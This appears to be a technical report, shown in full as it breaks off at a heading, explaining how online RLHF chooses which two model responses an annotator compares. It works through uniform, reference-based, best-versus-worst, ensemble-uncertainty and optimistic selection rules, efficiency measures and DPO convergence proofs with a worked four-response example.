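# Choosing which responses to compare in online RLHF

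## Online RLHF and the choice of response pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. A training algorithm estimates what people prefer from many such picks and adjusts the language model to produce more of it. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which continues to collect them during training.

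Annotators' time is expensive, whereas a language model can write any number of answers to a prompt fairly cheaply. A selection rule therefore decides which two answers, called the response pair, the annotator sees. The simplest rule draws two answers at random from the current model. Others pair a new answer with one from the model that training started with, or choose the two answers whose predicted ranking is most uncertain. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) treats the choice as an exploration problem of finding the comparisons that would reduce uncertainty about people's preferences fastest.

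### The loop

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete version of the loop, built at Google DeepMind around a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The algorithm takes 64 prompts at a time. For each prompt, the current policy generates sixteen candidate responses. The policy is the language model, seen as a rule that gives every possible response a probability, and the current policy is the model at this point in training. The selection rule picks two of the sixteen responses, and the annotator chooses between them without judging the other fourteen. The algorithm then updates the reward model, a network that scores responses, followed by the policy, and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

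The simulated annotator in that experiment was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It computed the probability that a person would prefer each response, then chose one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers often simulate annotators because paying people for every trial run would cost too much.

Methods differ in how often they refresh the responses. In offline collection, every pair comes from the starting model. In iterative collection, the current policy produces a large round of pairs, and the policy trained with them produces the next round. Asghari and colleagues ran a version with rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, and retrained both networks from their starting points after each round. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, used still larger rounds, with a new pair for every prompt in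 the dataset. Fully online collection refreshes the responses at every batch. Papers use these terms differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called their system "online", but it retrained roughly once a week, so this report would call it iterative.

Fresh responses help because the policy, as it improves, produces answers better than any in the reward model's training comparisons, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on those answers. New comparisons add training data that covers them.

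The model that writes the responses need not be refreshed at every training step, though. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steps between refreshes. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark with a language model as judge, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Offline training raised this to 53.2%, refreshing every ten steps to 81.6%, and refreshing at every step to 83.1%. Every run used the same selection rule, pairing the candidates that a reward model scored highest and lowest, so the gap between 53.2% and 81.6% comes from the freshness of the responses. Comparing an offline baseline with an online method that also changes the selection rule therefore mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of fresher responses.

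### From one choice to a change in the model

To turn choices into training, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Under this model, annotators sometimes pick the worse response even when the difference is obvious. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any annotator's behaviour. This means that comparisons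 can't show how good a response is in absolute terms.

The remaining steps appear in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Write y_w for the response the annotator chose and y_l for the one that lost. The reward model trains by minimising

L(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

This loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one (about 0.05 when the score is 3 higher) and large when it scores the chosen response well below (about 3.05 when the score is 3 lower). Minimising the loss finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

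Next the policy π trains to earn high reward, with a charge for straying:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Without this KL penalty, the policy could shift toward strange responses that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

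The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, the value Feng and colleagues used, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7. A smaller β makes the policy favor high-reward responses more strongly. The formula is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, which is far too many to compute.

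Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets around the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels as soon as Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy being trained and the reference policy:

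L_DPO = − average of log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β log(π/π_ref), which is called the implicit reward. At β = 0.1, a response that is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy has an implicit reward of 0.14. A response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference has a negative implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger the more the rejected response's implicit reward exceeds the chosen one's.

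Because the policy now also serves as a reward model, a selection rule can use it to score candidates without a second network. At the start, however, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero. Feng and colleagues' rule depends on the difference between the two policies, so in the first round it amounts to choosing at random. Separate reward models are still useful despite DPO. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the labels, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method with a reward model.

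### Why the choice of pair matters

One prompt in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* asks whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and melons is positive or negative in sentiment. Sixteen candidate responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and an annotator choosing between those two can express at most a preference in phrasing. Comparing two other candidates, "positive" and "Neutral.", uses the same single label but gives some information about the right answer.

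*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified reward, a weighted sum of numerical features of the response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator's choice then depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. If that difference is close to zero, the predicted probability is close to one half whatever the weights are. Either choice therefore fits every set of weights about equally well, and the learner gains little information. However, Feng and colleagues' analysis finds that pairs of equal merit are among the most informative if the responses differ in substance.

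It is unclear how often random drawing would produce near-duplicates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that repeated answers from one model often share whole phrases, even on open-ended requests, and that answers from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time fell into just two visible clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of this. Its reanalysis does not find the two clusters, and it shows that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas pass the original paper's similarity threshold simply because both answers address the same prompt. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but a high similarity score is weak evidence that a particular comparison would be wasted. Near-duplicates probably become more common during training in any case. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF narrows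 the range of a model's responses, which would make the pairs less varied, and they deployed several versions of their model at once partly for that reason.

The selection rule can also change which policy training produces, causing problems that more labels would not fix. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and unlimited comparisons in which DPO can make the policy worse than it was at the start. DPO improves the policy if comparisons between the first and second responses vastly outnumber the rest, but with other proportions it makes the policy worse or leaves it unchanged. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds a similar but milder effect, in which skewed sampling of responses concentrates the trained policy on fewer answers and more even sampling keeps it diverse.

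### Four things called efficiency

Papers on selection rules nearly all claim efficiency, and they count different things. The most natural count is labels: how many comparisons does a method need to reach a given quality? Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, measure efficiency as the running total of queries to the annotator. Asghari and colleagues do much the same when they report that their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. (The baseline there is offline, so the tenfold gain includes the benefit of fresh responses.)

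Each comparison requires generating responses as well as labeling them, and Feng and colleagues set out how much work this takes. Random drawing generates two responses and shows both. A rule that generates eight and compares the best with the worst requires four times as much generation. It still needs only one labeled comparison if the implicit reward ranks the responses, but if the annotator has to score all eight, the annotation work also increases fourfold. Scoring takes time too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an active selection method with random choice using the same number of labels, and each cycle of the active method took about twenty times as long. Whether the extra time is justified depends on who the annotators are. Saving an hour of a specialist physician's time may justify a lot of computation, but saving a call to a small reward model justifies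 almost none.

A third measure is the number of training steps. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how many updates DPO needs to approach the ideal policy under different selection rules. Their main theorems assume that each update follows the exact gradient, as if the algorithm knew the preference probability for every possible pair. These theorems therefore don't show whether a rule that needs fewer updates also needs fewer labels.

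Finally, methods can be compared by the quality of the finished model at a given KL distance from the reference policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats that distance as a budget, because a policy that drifts too far starts to exploit errors in its reward signal. In its experiments on four datasets, win rates rose with KL distance and then fell. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL distance, so doubling the gain takes about four times the distance. Comparing two methods on reward alone can therefore favor one just because its policy moved further from the reference.

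In the fully online runs of Feng and colleagues, the ranking of two methods depends on whether KL distance is counted. Random drawing finished with an average reward of −4.96 at a KL distance of 21.50, while comparing the best of eight responses with the worst finished with a reward of −5.54 at a distance of 12.35. Subtracting β = 0.1 times the KL distance gives −7.11 for random drawing and −6.77 for best-versus-worst, so the method with the lower reward scores higher on the objective that both were trained to maximize.

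### Choosing responses and choosing prompts

A label can also be wasted because the prompt was a poor choice, and selecting prompts is a separate decision from selecting responses. Das and colleagues prove that prompt selection can matter a great deal. In their example, there are N prompts with two possible responses each, and far fewer than N labels are available. All but one of the prompts teach the learner the same thing, and the remaining prompt requires it to learn something different. A learner that samples prompts at random will very probably never see that prompt, and what it has learnt from the others leads it to the wrong answer there. No rule for selecting responses could help, because each prompt has only one possible pair.

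This is a worst-case result. Das and colleagues score a policy by its worst prompt, and the learner in their example gets every other prompt right, so its average performance would be close to perfect. The result is more a reason to care about rare prompts than a sign that random prompts ruin ordinary training.

Many practical methods select both the prompts and the pairs, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the pair rule. In Singhal and colleagues' system, a group of reward models votes for the best of twenty candidate responses. Prompts on which the votes scatter go to the annotator, and the group labels the rest itself. A separate rule then picks the pair. Oh and colleagues tested an active method that first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are most unpredictable, then takes the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. If either method does better or worse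 than random choice, the pair rule may account for only part of the difference. Asghari and colleagues' experiment isolates the pair rule better, because every prompt receives exactly one comparison whichever rule is in use. They leave the selection of prompts to future work.

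## How each rule picks a pair

To compare the rules, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and three reward models have scored each one. The models were trained on the same labels but started from different random weights. Their scores are close for A, C and D but differ for B.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean score | Reference policy | Current policy |
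|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The last column comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1 and the mean score as the reward. For A, this gives 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 before dividing by 1.91, the total over all four responses. Training has moved the model away from D, which it used to write half the time, and towards A and B.

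With a real language model, rules that compare several candidates consider only the few responses the model has just generated. For those rules, A to D stand for these responses.

### Uniform selection

In practice, uniform selection means drawing two responses independently from the current policy and showing both to the annotator. It takes two generations and one comparison, with no need to score the responses. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and describes it as the standard practice.

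In the example, the chance of drawing A and B, in either order, is 2 × 0.39 × 0.26, or about 0.20. The chance of drawing A and D is only 0.07, because the current policy rarely writes D. In 29% of cases both draws give the same response, and a label would be useless. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore redraw the second response until it differs from the first, which here raises the chance of drawing A and B to 0.30. Redrawing removes only exact repeats, so "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." could still be paired.

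How the model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, also affects which pairs come up. Asghari and colleagues generate candidate responses by sampling each token from the five most likely ones. When they evaluate a policy, they always take the most likely token. Generating candidates that way would give identical responses to each prompt, so there would be nothing to compare.

Their version of random choice draws sixteen responses and picks two at random, which gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing only two. It requires generating eight times as many responses, but the extra ones are useful elsewhere in training, and random choice then has as many responses to choose from as the uncertainty-based rule it is compared with.

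In some theoretical work, "uniform" has another meaning. Shi and colleagues define a uniform sampler as one that draws both responses from the set of all possible responses, with every response equally likely regardless of its probability under the policy. In the example, each of the six pairs then has a probability of 0.125, and the remaining 0.25 goes to repeats. This sampler can't be used with a real language model because almost every possible string of words is nonsense. To connect it to practice, they replace the equal weights with another distribution over responses. Ordinary DPO with responses from the current policy then counts as their uniform case.

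The difference between the two meanings grows during training. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, D appears in 44% of comparisons, however bad it is. If responses are drawn from the current policy, D appears in 18%, and that share falls further if the policy keeps improving. A theorem about the first kind of sampling does not necessarily hold for the second.

### Policy-versus-reference selection

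This rule takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, place it in the following loop, which starts with the current policy equal to the reference policy:

1. Draw a prompt at random.
2. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Ask the annotator which is better.
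4. Fit the reward estimate to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. Set the current policy to the best policy for that estimate under the KL penalty, and return to step 1.

Each round needs two generations and one comparison, the same as uniform selection. The reference policy has to stay available, but the KL penalty and the DPO loss require that anyway. Step 5 is only possible in theory, and training runs on real models take gradient steps towards the best policy instead.

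Wu and colleagues call the method greedy because step 5 uses the reward estimate without changing it. Earlier algorithms with theoretical guarantees either added an exploration bonus to the estimate or drew the second response from a policy built to be as uncertain as possible relative to the first. The best policy is still random because of the KL penalty, so a greedy method does not always give the model's top answer. In the example, the policy writes A only 39% of the time.

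The rule has a 0.20 chance of picking A–D and a 0.06 chance of picking A–B. These chances are nearly swapped when both responses are drawn from the current policy. Most of the A–D pairs combine A from the current policy with D from the reference policy, which still produces D half the time. The average difference in mean score between the two responses, counting identical responses as zero, is 1.56 for this rule and 0.95 for two draws from the current policy.

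At the start of training, the two rules are identical because the current policy and the reference are the same model. Each rule draws two responses from that model, with a 0.02 chance of A–B and a 0.10 chance of A–D. The rules differ only once the current policy moves away from the reference. By the stage shown in the table, 55% of policy-versus-reference comparisons include D, which the current policy seldom writes. Much of the dispute about the policy-versus-reference rule is over whether comparisons with D waste labels or give a useful fixed point of comparison.

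### Best-versus-worst selection

Best-versus-worst selection generates N responses, scores them all, and sends the highest and lowest scored to the annotator. In the example, it picks A–D based on mean scores. All three models give A a 95% chance of winning, so the label will usually confirm what they already predict.

Generating more candidates takes more compute and also makes the chosen pairs more extreme. The rule picks A–D whenever both A and D are among the candidates. If the candidates are drawn independently from the current policy, this happens 7% of the time with two candidates, 54% with eight, and 80% with sixteen.

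Ranking the candidates with the annotator takes more labels than ranking them with the implicit reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the annotator, a judge model that scores thirty responses per prompt, one from each of thirty language models. It also includes a variant from the UltraFeedback dataset that scores only four random responses and pairs the best with a random one of the other three.

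Some training systems use best-versus-worst pairs without showing them to an annotator. In the online method of Asghari and colleagues, the annotator compares two random candidates out of sixteen. The reward model learns from that choice, and the policy also trains on the candidates that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. When Singhal and colleagues use their reward models to label a pair, they choose the pair whose average predicted choice is furthest from 50%, which in the example is again A–D. When they have to pay for a label, they choose an uncertain pair, because paying someone to label a pair with an obvious winner adds little to the reward model, even though that pair is a safe training example for the policy.

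The mixed samplers of Shi and colleagues and the PILAF rule of Feng and colleagues are softer versions. They combine ordinary draws with pairs from two altered policies, one tilted towards responses with high implicit reward and the other away from them.

### What an ensemble measures

The remaining rules need an estimate of how uncertain the learner is, which a single reward model does not provide. It might give A a 57% chance of beating B because thousands of labels show that people are split, or because its training data contained nothing like either response. The usual solution is an ensemble, a group of reward models that train on the same labels from different starting weights. The models should converge on similar predictions when the labels are sufficient to determine them, but otherwise the different starting weights lead to different predictions.

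Training many complete reward models would take a lot of computation, so the members usually share most of their parts. One large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each member is a small network, called a head, that converts those numbers into a score. Dwaracherla and colleagues use ten heads. Asghari and colleagues use a hundred. Each of their heads adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one, so that each member keeps its own default scores where there are no labels. Even so, the heads add well under 5% to the model's nine billion parameters.

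These heads' scores can drift apart without any real disagreement, because only reward gaps affect the predicted choices. If Model 2 in the example added 10 to every score, its predictions would stay the same, but the standard deviation of A's score across the three models would rise from 0 to 4.7. Melikidze and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each head's scores centred near zero. A second term keeps each head's weights close to their random starting values, because otherwise all the heads could converge on one solution and stop disagreeing even where there is no evidence.

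Models can predict a preference close to 50% without disagreeing. Suppose the candidates also included a fifth response, E, that all three models scored 2, the same as A. Every model would then give A a 50% chance of beating E. Because the models already agree, a label for this pair would barely change their predictions. For A–B, the average prediction is nearly as even, at 57%, but the individual predictions are 27%, 88% and 55%, so either label would count against at least one of the models.

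Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turn this distinction into a formula. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the members' predictions for a pair. The expected information from a label is

information = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy H measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.693 with natural logarithms. For A–B, the entropy of the average prediction is 0.684 and the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.545, so the label carries 0.139 units of information about which model is right. For A–E, both terms are 0.693, so the difference is zero. The first term measures all the uncertainty about the label. Subtracting the second removes label noise and leaves epistemic uncertainty, the part that more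 labels would reduce.

A rule that used only the first term would choose A–E over A–B. Houlsby and colleagues point to experiments in which such a rule kept choosing the noisiest examples, where there was little left to learn. Preference data contains plenty of noise. When the simulated annotator of Dwaracherla and colleagues, trained on human comparisons, labels the same pair twice, the two labels match only 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. They attribute most of this disagreement to differences between raters.

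Subtracting the noise should be enough in principle, but Singhal and colleagues also discard any pair whose individual predictions have an average entropy above 0.6. This filter removes A–E and keeps A–B, but it can also remove pairs worth asking about. If half the models gave a response a 30% chance of winning and the other half gave it 70%, their predictions would favor opposite responses, yet the average entropy would be 0.61 and the filter would drop the pair. In their training runs, the filter made only a small difference, mostly in the second half. Their simulated annotator always picks the response it scores higher, so the runs had no random label noise for the filter to avoid. Noisy human labels would be a better test.

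The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. All three models give A a score of 2, but they could all be making the same error, especially if they share the large network underneath. Dwaracherla and colleagues did check that their ensemble's uncertainty was informative. The ensemble predicted single choices about as accurately as one reward model, but it was much better at predicting several choices jointly, which depends on estimating which errors are likely to occur together.

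### Maximum variance of the predicted choice

The most direct uncertainty-maximising rule picks the pair on which the members' predictions are most spread out. Asghari and colleagues apply it to each prompt as follows:

1. Generate sixteen candidates from the current policy.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, compute the probability that the first response wins according to each of the hundred ensemble members.
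3. Calculate the variance of those hundred probabilities.
4. Send the pair with the largest variance to the annotator.

This rule requires sixteen generations and one comparison. The large network needs to process each candidate only once, so using a hundred ensemble members adds little computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues, who call the rule infomax, generate a hundred candidates per prompt. This gives 4,950 possible pairs and requires fifty times as much generation as uniform selection. They estimate the variance from thirty random draws among their ten heads.

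In the example, the rule picks A–B, which has a variance of 0.063. The variance is 0.054 for B–C and 0.012 for B–D. The other three pairs have a variance of zero because the models disagree only about B. Houlsby and colleagues' formula also ranks A–B first, at 0.139, and B–C second, at 0.131.

B–D scores low even though its reward gap varies as much across the models as the gap between A and B, with a variance of 1.52 in both cases. The difference arises when the sigmoid turns gaps into probabilities. The gap between B and D ranges from 1 to 4, so every model predicts that B wins, with probabilities from 73% to 98%. The gap between A and B ranges from −1 to 2, so the predicted winner depends on the model. Maximum variance therefore favours pairs that are both uncertain and fairly close in estimated quality.

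Asghari and colleagues give examples of such pairs from a reading-comprehension task about a United States executive order on gold. The pair with the smallest variance consists of two nearly identical sentences. In the pair with the largest variance, both responses give the same reason for the order but support it with quite different explanations. The researchers chose these pairs using the ensemble's initial weights, before training it on any labels. At that stage, the disagreement comes entirely from how random networks score differences in the text, so the rule mostly finds responses that are unlike each other. The rule can't respond to gaps in what the ensemble has learned from labels until it has been trained on some.

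A second weakness appears when the models disagree about a poor response. Suppose they scored D at 1.5, −1 and −3.5, which leaves its mean at −1. C–D would then have the largest variance, 0.093. Every model still ranks A above both C and D, so the label would resolve a disagreement about two responses that a good policy should avoid anyway. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe this as a possible limitation of infomax, which selects pairs for information about rewards whether or not that information helps to find the best response.

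The rule also accounts for only the next label. According to Houlsby and colleagues, finding the most informative set of labels is computationally intractable in general, and choosing the best next one is the usual approximation. When a system selects 64 pairs at once, as Asghari and colleagues' does, it picks each without the labels of the other 63, so several may resolve the same uncertainty.

### Double Thompson sampling

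Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what the learner knows. An ensemble makes this easy to approximate, since picking a member at random and taking its favourite response has roughly that effect. Double Thompson sampling does so twice to get a pair. In the version of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the steps are:

1. Generate a hundred candidates.
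2. Pick one ensemble member at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
3. Pick a member at random again and take its highest-scored candidate.
4. If the two candidates are the same, repeat step 3. After thirty failed attempts, choose the second response at random.

With the same number of candidates, generating responses takes as much compute as it does for infomax, but scoring is simpler because the rule doesn't go through every pair. In the example, Model 1 ranks B first, while Models 2 and 3 rank A first, so the first response is A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Redrawing then gives the other response, so the pair is almost always A–B.

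Maximum variance also picked A–B, but it switches to C–D if D's scores change to 1.5, −1 and −3.5. Double Thompson sampling still picks A–B, because no model ranks C or D first. It compares only responses that might be the best, so it leaves the models' disagreement about a bad response unresolved as long as no model ranks that response first.

If all the models agree on the best candidate, the redraws can't produce a different one, so the rule picks the second response at random. It then compares the estimated best response with an arbitrary one, which is more like best-versus-worst selection than a search for uncertainty.

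Melikidze and colleagues use a different approximation, drawing each response's score at random from a range around its ensemble mean and picking the response with the highest draw. With a range of one standard deviation either side, B beats A in 34% of draws, close to the one in three above. The two methods would differ more if the responses' scores rose and fell together across ensemble members, because drawing each score separately discards that correlation, while using a single member's scores keeps it.

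Singhal and colleagues combine Thompson sampling with variance. The first response is whichever of twenty candidates a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest. The second is the candidate whose reward gap to the first varies most across the ensemble, after the filter has removed the noisiest pairs. If the first response is A, the second is B. A, C and D tie with a variance of 1.52 if the first is B, because this version uses the variance of the reward gap rather than of the probability.

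Boltzmann exploration is a simpler rule that can imitate some of this with just one reward model. It draws two candidates with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the highest scores. At a very low temperature it takes the two highest-scored candidates, which are again A and B. It would pick the same two if all three models gave B exactly 1.6, leaving no disagreement to resolve.

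### Optimistic scores

Optimistic rules raise the estimate for a response or pair according to how uncertain it is, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation. The result is called an upper confidence bound. A lower confidence bound subtracts the same amount. With a multiple of one, B's bounds in the example are 0.37 and 2.83, while the bounds for A, C and D equal their means because the models agree about them.

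Optimism about single responses leads to A–B, the two with the highest upper bounds. The DeltaUCB rule of Melikidze and colleagues instead applies optimism to the gap between responses. It picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. This difference is 3 for A–D and 3.83 for B–D, so the rule picks B–D. Melikidze and colleagues also test DRTS, a related randomised rule that pairs the best response in one random draw with the worst in another.

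If the multiple is below about 0.32, the bonus for B is too small to lift it above A, and the rule picks A–D, as best-versus-worst selection does. Larger multiples give more weight to uncertainty, but the rule always favours pairs that could differ greatly in quality.

*UBP2* (2026) applies optimism to the predicted choice instead of the scores. It comes from preference-based reinforcement learning outside language models, where the annotator compares two stretches of an agent's behaviour. For each pair, it adds the average predicted probability that the first option wins to the standard deviation of that probability across the ensemble. B–D gets 0.885 + 0.110 = 0.995 and A–D gets 0.953 + 0 = 0.953, so the rule picks B–D again. The algorithm ranks pairs from the whole pool by this total and requests labels for those at the top, so it also chooses which situations to ask about.

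MaxMinLCB, another method in Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, uses the same bounds cautiously. It first picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival. This is A, whose chance of beating B is at least 30% under the bounds. It then picks B, the rival against which A's worst-case chance is lowest. The rule therefore returns to A–B, despite its caution.

### Different kinds of pair

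All the main rules can work with a single comparison per prompt. They differ in how many responses they need, what they need to score those responses, and which pair they choose.

| Rule | Responses generated | Scoring needed | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from the current policy | 2 | none | A–B 20%, A–D 7% |
| Policy-versus-reference | 2 | none | A–B 6%, A–D 20% |
| Best-versus-worst | N | one reward model, or N judgements by the annotator | A–D |
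| Maximum variance | N | ensemble | A–B |
| Double Thompson sampling | N | ensemble | A–B |
| Largest optimistic gap | N | ensemble | B–D |

The rules pick different kinds of pairs. A–B pairs two good responses, and it is unclear which is better. A–D pairs a good response with a bad one, and A is almost certainly better. B–D might have the largest difference in quality, depending on which model is right about B. If an experiment finds one rule better than another, the reason may be that the rule's pairs suit the training method used, and a different method could reverse the result.

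The names of the rules can be misleading. Oh and colleagues describe APL, the active method they test, as uncertainty-based, but it chooses the pair with the widest gap in implicit reward. Given the mean scores in the example, it would choose A–D, a pair on which the three models fully agree.

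## How fast training converges under each rule

Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need far fewer training steps when the selection rule favours pairs with a wide reward gap than when it treats all responses alike. Their proof covers a heavily simplified version of training, and several of the simplifications affect what the result means in practice.

### A table of responses

The simplified problem has one prompt and a short list of responses, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The policy is a table with one adjustable number per response, and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. Training starts at the reference policy and minimises the DPO loss. Each step follows the exact gradient, which is the gradient that unlimited labels would give.

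For each pair of responses, the error is

δ(y₁, y₂) = [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] − [ β log( π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) ].

The first bracket is the true reward gap and the second is the implicit reward gap. All implicit rewards are zero at the start, so the error equals the true gap and is at most 1. If the error reaches zero for every pair, the policy is the best possible under the KL penalty.

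Under uniform selection from the whole list, each pair's error is at most 0.588^T after T steps. DPO-Mix-P combines uniform draws with draws guided by the ratio of the current policy to the reference policy, and its error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the first bound is about 0.07 and the second is about 2 in 10 million.

Uniform selection converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by about the same factor at every step. DPO-Mix-P converges quadratically, meaning each new error is at most a constant times the square of the last one, so an error of 0.01 becomes less than 0.0001.

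Both results are upper bounds, so they don't rule out much faster convergence under uniform selection. Shi and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, where the error under uniform selection can't fall faster than linearly if training starts close enough to the best policy. This holds for every step size up to twice the one used in the upper bound. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so it matches the upper bound only in the type of convergence.

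### Why the slope of the sigmoid matters

The difference comes from the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO is supposed to correct errors in reward gaps, but its gradient depends on errors in predicted choices:

σ(true gap) − σ(implicit gap).

A small error in the estimated reward gap between two responses changes the predicted preference probability by roughly the error multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. The same error therefore produces a much weaker correction when the two responses differ greatly in quality.

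The mixed sampler compensates by drawing each pair with probability inversely proportional to the slope. The two factors cancel, so each pair contributes a correction proportional to its error. With the right step size, the update removes the linear part of the error. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the sigmoid and is proportional to the square of the original error.

A case with just two responses makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the implicit gap is g. With the step size from the theorems, the two updates are

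uniform: g + 4 [ σ(1) − σ(g) ]

mixed: g + [ σ(1) − σ(g) ] / σ′(g),

where σ′ is the slope. The uniform update treats the slope as if it were always 1/4. The mixed update uses the slope at the current estimate, which makes it Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, applied to σ(g) = σ(1).

| Steps | Error with the uniform update | Error with the mixed update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
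| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0000004 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.00000000000003 |

The first step is the same under both rules, because all implicit gaps are zero and the slope is 1/4 everywhere. After that, the mixed update converges faster, and its lead grows quickly.

With two responses, there is only one pair, and a larger step size would give uniform selection the same advantage. This doesn't work with three responses, because no single step size suits all three pairs. In the lower-bound example, the pairs have gaps of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and slopes of 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197, so the sampler has to adjust how often it chooses each pair.

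To draw pairs in these proportions, Shi and colleagues use the identity

1 / σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

The sampler mixes two kinds of pair. The 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The other two terms correspond to tilted pairs, in which one response is drawn with probability proportional to e^reward and the other with probability proportional to e^(−reward).

One version, DPO-Mix-R, has an even smaller error bound of 0.5^(2^T − 1), but it uses the true rewards, which nobody knows in practice. DPO-Mix-P replaces them with implicit rewards, so e^reward becomes (π/π_ref)^β.

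The tilt is mild for the rewards in the theorem. DPO-Mix-R draws a pair with a reward gap of 1 only 27% more often than a pair with equal rewards. It draws a pair with a gap of 3 more than five times as often. In the earlier example with responses A to D, DPO-Mix-P would draw A–D 32% of the time and A–B 6%, whereas uniform selection draws each 12.5% of the time.

Maximum variance picked A–B instead, because it selects pairs whose labels would change the learner's estimates. Exact gradients are equivalent to unlimited labels for every pair, so the mixed sampler only has to balance the sizes of the corrections.

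### How the practical rules fit in

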